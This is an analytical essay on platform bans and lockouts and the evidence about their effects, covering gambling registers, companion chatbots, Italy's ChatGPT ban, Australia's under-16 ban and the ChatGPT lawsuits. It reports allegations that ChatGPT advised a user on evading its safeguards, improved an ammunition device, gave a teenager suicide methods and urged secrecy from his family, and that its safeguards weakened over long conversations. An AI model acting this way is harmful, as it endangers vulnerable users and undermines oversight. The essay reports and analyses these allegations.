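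Gamstop is stricter about early cancellation and does not remove an exclusion before its term ends. Since December 2024, users have also been able to choose a five-year exclusion that renews itself. Despite the stricter rules, Gamstop reported that registrations in the first half of 2026 were 16% higher than a year earlier, with a record 12,236 in May. Among younger users, 38% chose the six-month minimum, compared with a quarter of all users. The rise in registrations shows that people want the service, but it could also mean that more people are getting into trouble with gambling.

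People who leave the register often come back. In the second quarter of 2025, Gamstop recorded 9,980 removals and 7,508 reinstatements. These may not be the same people, so the figures don't give a rate of return.

Gamstop's annual review includes the story of Deb, who had gone bankrupt and attempted suicide before she signed up for a five-year exclusion. She tried to get round it, failed, and later credited it with saving her life. She renewed as soon as it ended, and has since made a film for Gamstop explaining why it does not let people out early. Gamstop chose to publish her story, and someone who lost money on an illegal site after being refused an early exit might see the policy differently.

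## What happened when online services banned users or shut them out

Most people on a gambling register asked to be there, but online services and governments have shut out far larger groups without being asked, sometimes millions of people within weeks. Researchers can study these blocks as natural experiments, which are events outside their control that separate people much as an experiment would. They compare behaviour before and after the block, or the people it affected with similar people elsewhere. Because the block applies to willing and unwilling people alike, the results don't depend on who chose to sign up. But the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time can be mistaken for effects of the block.

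### Character.AI closes chat to under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its invented characters. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Character.AI first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, then ended the chats on 25 November. The teenagers kept their accounts, and the company promised them other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

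According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, said that the service had about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10% of them gave their age as under 18. The restriction affected up to 2 million declared minors, plus an unknown number who had lied about their age. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reported that the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier protections, including filtered characters and notices about time spent. Anand expected more to leave but could not say how many would stay for the new features.

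The company does not appear to have published the answer, and it can't be worked out from later figures. In November 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported a claim by state attorneys general that Character.AI held data from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. That figure is for accounts, including any inactive ones, while Anand's was for people active in a given month, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

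Total traffic is also a poor guide. Similarweb's estimates of website visits do not separate out under-18s, as Sherwood News' *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* noted. Adults had their own reasons to leave. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described a revolt over advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, which *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributed to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Any of these could explain a fall in visits.

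Some teenagers probably never stopped using the service. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use it, described its age limits as easy to evade by signing up with a false age and reported anecdotal evidence that young people still got in. Stricter checks also have drawbacks. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examined users' accounts of companion chatbots, one person stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers or exposure. Others accepted the need for safeguards but objected to losing comfort and creative writing along with the sexual content. The same study also describes a chatbot that continued sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage, which shows why a company might give up on milder measures.

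### The apps that took in Character.AI's users

The best evidence on where people went after leaving Character.AI comes from the developers who recruited them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers of small companion apps for *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong said users from Character.AI communities came to his app, OpenCharacter, almost immediately. He gained the first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and the app now has 100,000.

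If all 100,000 had been teenagers shut out of Character.AI, they would be about 5% of 2 million. The share who moved could be higher or lower than that, because some of the 100,000 were surely adults (Luong's app collected no ages), and the developers' figures leave out other teenagers who went to larger uncensored services.

The investigation found that many of the apps checked age with only a tick box. The reporters also found characters built around incest and self-harm, including a popular one seeking a "perfect suicide partner". Noé Campo, whose app Seewa AI promised that conversations were encrypted and private, could read all of them. Luong's app let users connect models with their safety training removed.

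A teenager who moved to one of these apps could easily come to more harm than before. In the earlier comparison between ending a conversation and redirecting it, r, the ratio of harm elsewhere to harm here, would then be well above one. Nobody has measured r, because the reporters looked at what the apps offered, not at what happened to the people who joined.

The under-18s who stayed may soon lose their remaining access. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. Adults would keep their characters and chat histories. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

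### Distress when a companion changes

The cut-off distressed some teenagers. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025). KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that, before the cut-off, a bioethics professor at Berkeley had asked California to warn parents that children might harm themselves. Character.AI said it had consulted experts, lowered the daily limit first and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. It also gave some of the young users who chatted the most several more weeks of hour-long chats.

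Researchers know more about an earlier case. In February 2023, Replika, an app that gives each user a single AI companion, removed erotic roleplay worldwide. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), a companion that used to play along now replied "let's change the subject". This was a refusal and a crude redirection rather than a lockout, since users kept their companions, but many still felt that the companion they knew had gone.

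*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) compared posts in Replika's Reddit community before and after the update. The share that concerned mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, a fivefold rise that amounts to about five extra posts per thousand. Unhappy people may also have posted more often, or joined the forum to complain, in which case the share would have risen more than distress did. Still, the users' existing loneliness can't easily explain the rise, because it had not changed overnight.

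*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of a favourite app, brand, voice assistant or car. Only the loss of a pet ranked higher. In the comparison of Reddit posts, users who described a chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health after an update. A company can't identify these users from an account number alone.

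Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a general pattern across 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a platform changed or ended people's relationships with an AI, including Character.AI's closure to minors. For each, they used the earlier trend in Reddit posts and posts from comparison communities to predict what would have followed if nothing had changed. They estimated the effect by comparing that prediction with the actual posts.

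Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose as soon as the changes began. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship, or when the company offered people little help with the change, such as a way to export their chats.

The way Do and colleagues chose events inflates their result. They included every event in which users lost their companion completely, but included other changes only if there was a documented negative reaction, which left out the changes that didn't upset users. This selection affects the comparison between events less, although the platforms that offered the least help may have differed in other ways. For example, a company in financial trouble may have worried its users for months before closing abruptly.

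### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. After an angry reaction it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then withdrew it from developers in February 2026. Some users felt that they had lost someone, even though they kept their accounts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, quotes one user as saying of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

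Not all of the complaints were about grief, so counting every protest as distress would overstate the harm. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user had "cried all morning", while an English-speaking user mainly objected that the new model struggled with reasoning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that the newer models were cold. It did not find them less empathetic, so people may care more about a model's familiar voice than about its kindness.

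Replika's update produced the stronger reaction, with more sadness and more talk that a companion's personality had vanished entirely. That makes sense if people come to Replika for a relationship and to ChatGPT mostly for other things. It also suggests that the same lockout could hurt Nadia much more than it would hurt someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets.

When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere. Do and colleagues describe a study by Banks, who collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Most found the loss emotionally complex, and many compared it to a death. This kind of displacement rarely appears in gambling research, since gamblers who change casinos do not usually try to recreate what they left behind.

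Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when an immersive AI interaction ended with a warning than when it ended suddenly. The difference was greatest among those most attached to the interaction. The experiment compared two kinds of ending, so it can't show whether ending is better than continuing, but it is a good reason to tell Nadia at half past eleven that the chat will close at midnight. Some of Character.AI's users grieved despite almost four weeks' notice, though we don't know whether they would have grieved more without it.

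Someone who loses access to something harmful they depended on may feel terrible for two weeks and better a few months later, so early distress doesn't prove that the loss was a mistake. The studies of Reddit posts mostly cover those first weeks. They give a reason to set a higher value for A, the harm of leaving an at-risk person without help, but little evidence about whether that person is better off a year later.

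### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service in the country for about four weeks. The block was unrelated to users' behavior, so it shows what ordinary users lose when they can't use a chatbot and how quickly they regain access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. To estimate the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban, they subtracted the change in output elsewhere from the change in Italy. Italian output fell by around half over the first two business days, then recovered.

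The researchers also found a rise in the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and in Google searches for tools that get round censorship. This suggests that programmers lost two days to finding a workaround, but the data cover all Italian internet users, and nobody has matched them to the programmers. Some programmers may have switched to other tools or caught up on delayed work.

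Later estimates suggest the loss was smaller and less uniform. *Beyond Code* (2025) put the immediate fall in Italian developers' productivity at 8.7%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers at first produced more and better work during the ban, though the gain shrank over the following days. ChatGPT may have been distracting them, though according to the paper, distraction would not explain why experience made a difference.

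*Beyond Code* explains that circumvention also hides part of the effect. Anyone who kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, still counts as blocked in the data. If a quarter of developers did so, an 8.7% fall across all developers would mean a fall of about 11.6% among those who lost access. The true share is unknown because the researchers had data on how often people searched for VPNs but not on how many used them to reach ChatGPT, though many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

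For an ordinary user, then, a short block looks more like a nuisance than a disaster, which supports a fairly low value for L, the loss to someone wrongly cut off. The Italian ban is weaker evidence about permanent bans. Everyone in Italy lost ChatGPT together and expected it might return. If a company permanently closes a novelist's account by mistake, she falls behind colleagues who still have theirs, and a VPN would not get her back in, because the company has blocked her account rather than a whole country.

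### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

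eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, has also asked children what they were doing, and their answers make the ban look less successful than those totals do. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* describes the study, which began with 4,121 children and their parents. eSafety followed up with 1,021 families about three months after the ban started, and based its main results on 803 children aged 10 to 15. The last row below is the difference between the first two, and assumes that every child with an account used it.

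| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Used social media | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media without an account | 33.5% | 39.4% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth and use by about a twentieth, so more than half of the fall in account ownership was replaced by use without an account. A child can watch videos on a platform without logging in, or borrow a brother's phone. Millions of accounts were closed, but the changes could still be this modest because one child can hold several accounts and some of the closed accounts may have been dormant.

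FBC News reported in *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) that most children were using social media as often in March as before the ban, while their parents had become less aware of what they did. If a child hides an activity from adults who might step in, it can become more dangerous even if the child does it no more often.

Other surveys show similar results among children who previously had accounts. The broadcaster SBS reported that in eSafety's January survey of 898 parents, about seven in ten children who had previously used the main apps still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, and about half still had one on YouTube. A poll for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British online safety charity, found that 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds with earlier accounts still had access. The regulator's 42.1% is much lower only because it is a share of all children,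 including those who never had an account.

Half of the children who still had accounts (50.2%) said that the platforms had not asked their age, so they had not evaded a block. Those who did face one usually changed a birth date, asked an older friend to open the account, or fooled software that estimates age from a face. Particle.news' *Australia's Under‑16 Social Media Ban Faces Widespread Evasion* reported little use of VPNs in the Molly Rose poll, unlike the rush to such tools in Italy. A VPN helps users get round a national block on a website, whereas children get past an age check by deception.

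No similar group of Australian children was exempt from the law, so other changes could have affected the figures. The children were also several months older at the second survey, and older children use more social media, which would hide some of the ban's effect. But some children may have been reluctant to tell a government regulator that they still had an account, which would exaggerate the effect.

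The evidence so far comes from a period when platforms had only partly applied the law. In eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that the companies could already comply, and her agency has moved to enforcement. Its evaluation will run for two years, and as Internet Retailing noted, the first report does not aim to judge whether the policy works in the long term. It also can't yet show much about whether children move to apps the law doesn't cover, since most had no need to move. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how Australian children get past age checks, notes that Britain, France and Germany are already citing the ban in their own debates.

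### China's limits on gaming time

China has tried to limit how long children play online games instead of shutting them out. Since November 2019, companies have had to make players register under their real names and limit under-18s to an hour and a half of play a day, or three hours on public holidays. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* traces the system to standards that officials began drafting in 2005.

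*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* tested China's 2019 playtime rule using more than seven billion hours of play data. The researchers had said in advance that they would count only a doubling or halving of the odds of heavy play as practically significant. No two weeks, before or after the rule, differed by that much. If anything, heavy play was slightly more likely afterwards, with odds 1.14 times as high.

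The data cover Chinese players in general, but the rule restricted only minors. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and every one of them stopped, the odds of heavy play would fall by about 20%, well short of the 50% that the researchers had set as their threshold. Missing that threshold therefore doesn't rule out a real benefit to children. The slight rise is harder for the policy's defenders to explain, because heavy play among adults would have to have grown by more than it fell among minors.

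The records also contain over 2.4 billion player profiles, far more than China's population. A teenager who reached the limit on one profile and continued on a parent's would appear in the data as two moderate players, or as a child who had stopped playing and a parent who had started. In 2021 China tightened the rule the study tested, allowing only one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, so the study can't show whether the stricter limit works.

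### Banned communities that moved

Reddit bans whole discussion groups as well as individuals, and some of these groups have set up again elsewhere. This gives researchers a rare record of the same community before and after a ban. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) covers two groups that moved to their own websites: r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships.

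Both communities shrank after moving to new sites, with significantly fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But posts by the group from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. The researchers worried that a smaller community might also be more extreme.

A community can become more hostile on average without any member changing. The next table uses invented numbers for a group in which everyone writes ten posts a day. Of the posts by the 100 committed members, 20% are hostile, compared with 5% of those by casual members. After the ban, all the committed members move to the new site, but most of the casual ones don't.

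| | Before the ban | On the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Committed members | 100 | 100 |
| Casual members | 900 | 200 |
| Posts a day | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Hostile posts a day | 650 | 300 |
| Share of posts that are hostile | 6.5% | 10% |

Posts on the new site are more hostile on average, but the total amount of hostility is less than half what it was. Anyone who looked only at the tone would conclude that the ban had backfired. To find out whether individual members became more hostile, researchers have to compare the same people before and after the move. Even that comparison can mislead, because an election or a scandal would make a political forum more hostile wherever it was hosted.

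The example also shows that the choice between ending a conversation and redirecting it depends on how many people carry on elsewhere, as well as on how much worse they behave. Only 30% of the members carry on (m = 0.3), but each does about 1.54 times as much harm as the average member did before (r = 1.54). Multiplying the two gives 0.46, the share of the original harm that remains, so the ban prevents just over half of it. In the earlier calculations, a value of 1.5 for r was enough to favour redirection, but half of the people carried on. Here, with the other values unchanged, ending comes out ahead by 11.9 to 7.5.

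Counting posts this way makes ten hostile posts ten times as bad as one. That may be the wrong measure for violence, since a single member who plans an attack matters more than any number of insults. If 700 casual members leave and one committed member becomes dangerous, the totals will look excellent, even though people who might have argued with him have also left.

*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) reviews evidence that banned users reduce their activity on mainstream sites, but that many join fringe sites, where they become more toxic. Members of r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit banned in 2015 for harassment, rebuilt their group on a similar site called Voat. A few people stay active on both kinds of site and bring what they picked up on the fringe one back to the mainstream one, which can undo part of the ban's benefit to the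 original platform.

### How much effort it takes to carry on

None of these cases has a full count of how many people stopped, got back in or moved elsewhere, but the effort needed to carry on seems to explain much of what happened. Most Australian children whom no platform asked for their age stayed, which took no effort. Italians needed a tool that takes a few minutes to install, and interest in such tools jumped within days. Members of the banned Reddit groups had to follow the others to an unfamiliar website, and the groups became much less active.

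The Reddit groups are also the only case in which researchers measured people's behaviour after the move, and they found signs of radicalisation in one of the two groups. The evidence on Character.AI's teenagers is about worse conditions on some of the apps they joined. That is a different problem, because a teenager who behaves exactly as before can still come to more harm on an app with no safeguards.

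Owen's situation is more like the Italians' than the Reddit members'. Someone who leaves Reddit for a fringe site loses their audience, which is why many people post. Owen has talked about his manager only to a chatbot, and another chatbot will answer him within a minute. If he were banned, he would lose his chat history and half-finished job applications, but nothing he needs to keep planning. The share of people who carry on after a chatbot ban could therefore be higher than in the banned communities, unless the ban itself persuades some of them to stop.

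## Individual cases of bans and of conversations that went on

Individual cases can show the exact step at which a ban or referral failed, which averages across thousands of users usually can't, but they don't show how often that step fails or what the person would have done otherwise. The best-known chatbot cases became public largely through lawsuits, in which each side picks the facts that help it, and the courts have so far decided very little.

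### The Tumbler Ridge ban

OpenAI closed a ChatGPT user's account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at their home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the user's account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and shared that account with them.

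The ban failed to keep her out, even though OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back. A better system might have stopped her from returning, but she could still have used another company's chatbot or planned the attack without one. O'Leary did not say whether the detector that flagged the first account also flagged the second. If the banned user also wrote about violence on the second account, OpenAI could have noticed those conversations without knowing who she was.

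OpenAI also did nothing beyond closing the account, so nobody outside the company learned what its reviewers had read. A ban stops a service from helping with an attack, but it warns no one, and the company can no longer see what the person is planning. That would have been true even if perfect account checks had kept her from opening another account. A report to the police in June would have drawn their attention to her either way.

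No one can know what the police would have done with a report. The Associated Press noted that she already had a history of contact with them over her mental health. Officers might have acted on OpenAI's information, or they might only have added it to an existing file.

The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who decided in June that no attack was imminent may well have been right. But a test for imminent danger can miss someone who becomes dangerous slowly.

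### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its test for contacting the police more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new test, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its violence detectors.

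British Columbia Premier David Eby called it "cold comfort" for the families that OpenAI would have informed the police under the new thresholds, AP reported.

OpenAI had started revising its test several months before the letter, probably before the attack. But O'Leary did not mention reviewing accounts that the company had banned under the old test. Such a review would be sensible after any such change, since the company has already found those users worrying enough to ban.

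A looser test would also send the police to more harmless people, which is easy to forget after a terrible case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company closes 10,000 accounts a year over violent conversations, and that five of those users go on to attack someone. If it reported all 10,000, the police would have to look into 2,000 people for every attacker. Those people might include the novelist with the stalking scene and someone like Nadia, who could find a police visit terrifying. If reviewers could cut the list to 200 people and keep four of the five attackers on it, the police would have to look into only 50 people for each attacker on the list. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that the old test could miss an attacker, but not that any particular new test strikes a better balance.

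### The chat logs and the lawsuits

Journalists have since reported much worse failures than an evaded ban. According to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT in September 2026, but did not disclose its sources. The magazine reported that the chatbot had advised her on how to get around its safeguards. A second article, in November, quoted unnamed sources as saying that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made and later suggested improvements.

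The public may soon be able to check these reports against the chat logs. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had fought to keep the logs sealed.

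The dates of the conversations will matter a great deal. Conversations from before the ban would help show what OpenAI's reviewers could have seen when they decided not to call the police. Later ones would show what help ChatGPT gave her because the ban had failed to keep her out.

The judge wrote that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Her ruling concerned access to documents, and she did not find that OpenAI had been negligent.

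Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

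OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. In British Columbia, the company is contesting the privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Altman has written to the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, but whether it had a legal duty to do so is still undecided.

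### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI did not close Adam Raine's account and, according to his family, never ended any of his conversations. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August.

The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family, and became his closest confidant.

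OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

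ChatGPT could have pointed Adam to help many times and still harmed him. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems classed 377 of the messages as self-harm content, and that the chatbot allegedly offered crisis resources only sometimes. If ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each in reply to a different one of those messages, it offered help after roughly a quarter of them. We also can't tell from the count whether he followed any of the referrals. If dozens had already failed, another was unlikely to work.

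*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the family's amended complaint, gives figures for how Adam's use grew. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Month in 2025 | Chats a day | Share with self-harm language | Such chats a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% | 1 or fewer |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 |

"Chats" here seems to mean messages. At 22 a day, there would have been nearly 700 messages with self-harm language in March alone, far more than the total of 377 that OpenAI's systems had classed as self-harm content. The family's lawyers may have used a broader definition, or the detector may have missed many messages, which would be a problem for a company that relies on detection to end dangerous conversations automatically.

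If the figures are roughly right, a system that compared Adam's use in March with his use in January could have detected the rise and alerted a human reviewer weeks before his death, without having to judge any one message correctly.

### An instruction to stay in the conversation

Adam's parents blame a change in OpenAI's rules. From 2022, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI told it to give people who discussed suicide room "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI published the guidelines, so anyone can check the wording, but the family's claim that the company wanted to keep people using the product remains an allegation.

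There is also a good reason to tell a chatbot to stay in the conversation. Crisis counsellors stay with callers in danger, and Anthropic tells Claude not to leave people at imminent risk. But a counsellor would not also answer questions about methods of self-harm. If the family is right, ChatGPT stayed as instructed but broke OpenAI's guideline against encouraging or enabling self-harm, which it had to follow for staying to be safe.

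OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In an August 2025 post quoted in the complaint, the company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

The family's lawyers also cite test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of single-message tests, but in only 73.5% of tests with several messages. The two sets of tests may have differed in other ways, and they can't show how often the model fails in real conversations. But the argument that ending a conversation abandons the user is much weaker if the chatbot may start giving dangerous answers as the conversation continues.

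### The request for automatic endings

When the Raines first sued OpenAI, they asked the court to make the company end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm or suicide (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their amended complaint also asks for refusals that users cannot get around, age checks, parental controls, and reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

Automatically ending the conversation might have interrupted Adam or kept dangerous information from him, but he could have got round it by opening a new chat. Telling his parents could have done more, because they could have stayed with him and found him treatment. Similarly, in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not tell anyone who was in a position to act.

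OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) explained that parents who use the company's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, receive safety notifications about their teenagers. It also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user might need support. Neither feature helps unless someone has set it up, and a teenager may be afraid of the parent who is notified.

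A lot would depend on what triggers an ending. The family's formal request covers discussion of methods, but elsewhere in the complaint the family asks for endings over "self-harm content" in general. That could include a girl telling someone for the first time that she wants to hurt herself. If the chatbot closed the conversation then, she might conclude that she shouldn't mention it again.

### The status of Raine and similar lawsuits

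No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had grouped several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) described lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother made a similar allegation about her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examined eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

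The number of lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots make people worse. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by early 2026. *News Alert* cites an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. On a service that size, many users would die after such a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The lawsuits also leave out anyone who talked to ChatGPT on a bad night and felt better. But if Altman's estimate is roughly right, a small improvement in how the chatbot responds could save many lives.

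### A ban that OpenAI reversed

A ban can also fail because the company lifts it. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the Raines, gives a woman's account of how her former boyfriend stalked her. She says that after months of heavy ChatGPT use he became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. He also used the chatbot, she says, to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

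According to the application, OpenAI closed his account in August 2025 over activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal after what it described as a careful review, but restored his access the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. The harassment continued and grew worse.

In November, the woman reported him to OpenAI by name. The company replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no sign that it did anything else. The police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges, including communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but he was free again in April because the state had delayed his transfer there.

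She then sued. Her lawyers asked the court to order OpenAI to shut him out of ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return, and give her his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to suspend his account and take some steps against new ones, but according to the lawyers it did not commit to warning other possible victims or working with the police. This account comes only from her lawyers, who wrote it to persuade a judge to act quickly.

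Even if every detail the woman gives is true, OpenAI may have been right to reject its stated reason for the ban, because the label concerned mass-casualty weapons and the danger she describes was mostly to her. A reviewer who checks only whether the label was correct could restore the account of someone who is dangerous in a different way. This ban would then appear in a company's statistics as a mistake corrected on appeal.

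The woman also knew what he did with the reports after ChatGPT wrote them, which the chat logs might not have shown. By November, OpenAI had both her complaint and its own earlier flag, which together made a stronger case for a ban than either did alone.

### People shut out by mistake

The man in the Doe case told OpenAI that access to his account was "a matter of life or death". Someone who depended on a chatbot and was banned by mistake might write the same thing, so a reviewer can't safely dismiss such a plea or accept it at face value.

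When a company wrongly shuts someone out, the harm is less likely to become public. A death can lead to a lawsuit, which can force a company to produce its records. A novelist who loses her account for a month and misses a deadline has little to gain from suing. Some of the people whose bans Anthropic overturned on appeal probably lost work, but the company's totals don't show how much. The Samaritans' call limit cut off Helen Timson, a documented case of someone left without help, though by a telephone line rather than a chatbot.

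An attack that follows a missed warning brings headlines and claims for damages, while even many wrongful bans may bring only appeals. This imbalance could push companies towards stricter rules than the evidence supports. A company could correct for this by contacting a random sample of people whose bans it overturned and asking what they had used the service for, how long they were without it, and what they did in the meantime.

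### Recovery after stopping

When a patient recovers from a delusion after giving up a chatbot, giving it up may not be what caused the recovery. Suppose Nadia goes into hospital, stops using the chatbot, and within two weeks no longer sees messages in number plates. She will also have slept properly, seen her sister every day and probably taken antipsychotic medication. Any of these could explain her recovery, and some episodes pass without treatment.

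A clinical case report, in which doctors describe one patient in detail, is more informative if it records the order of events. If Nadia's beliefs faded before she started medication, the drug could not have caused the early improvement. If they returned when she went back to the chatbot while still sleeping well and taking the same dose, and faded again when she stopped, the evidence that the chatbot contributed to them would be much stronger. Doctors use the same reasoning to judge whether a drug is causing a side effect. Giving Nadia the chatbot back as a test would be wrong, but some patients go back on their own.

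Her recovery would still be weak evidence for a lockout. She stopped in hospital, where she had nurses nearby and someone to talk to at three in the morning. If a company shut her out while she was alone at home, she would lose the chatbot without having that support.
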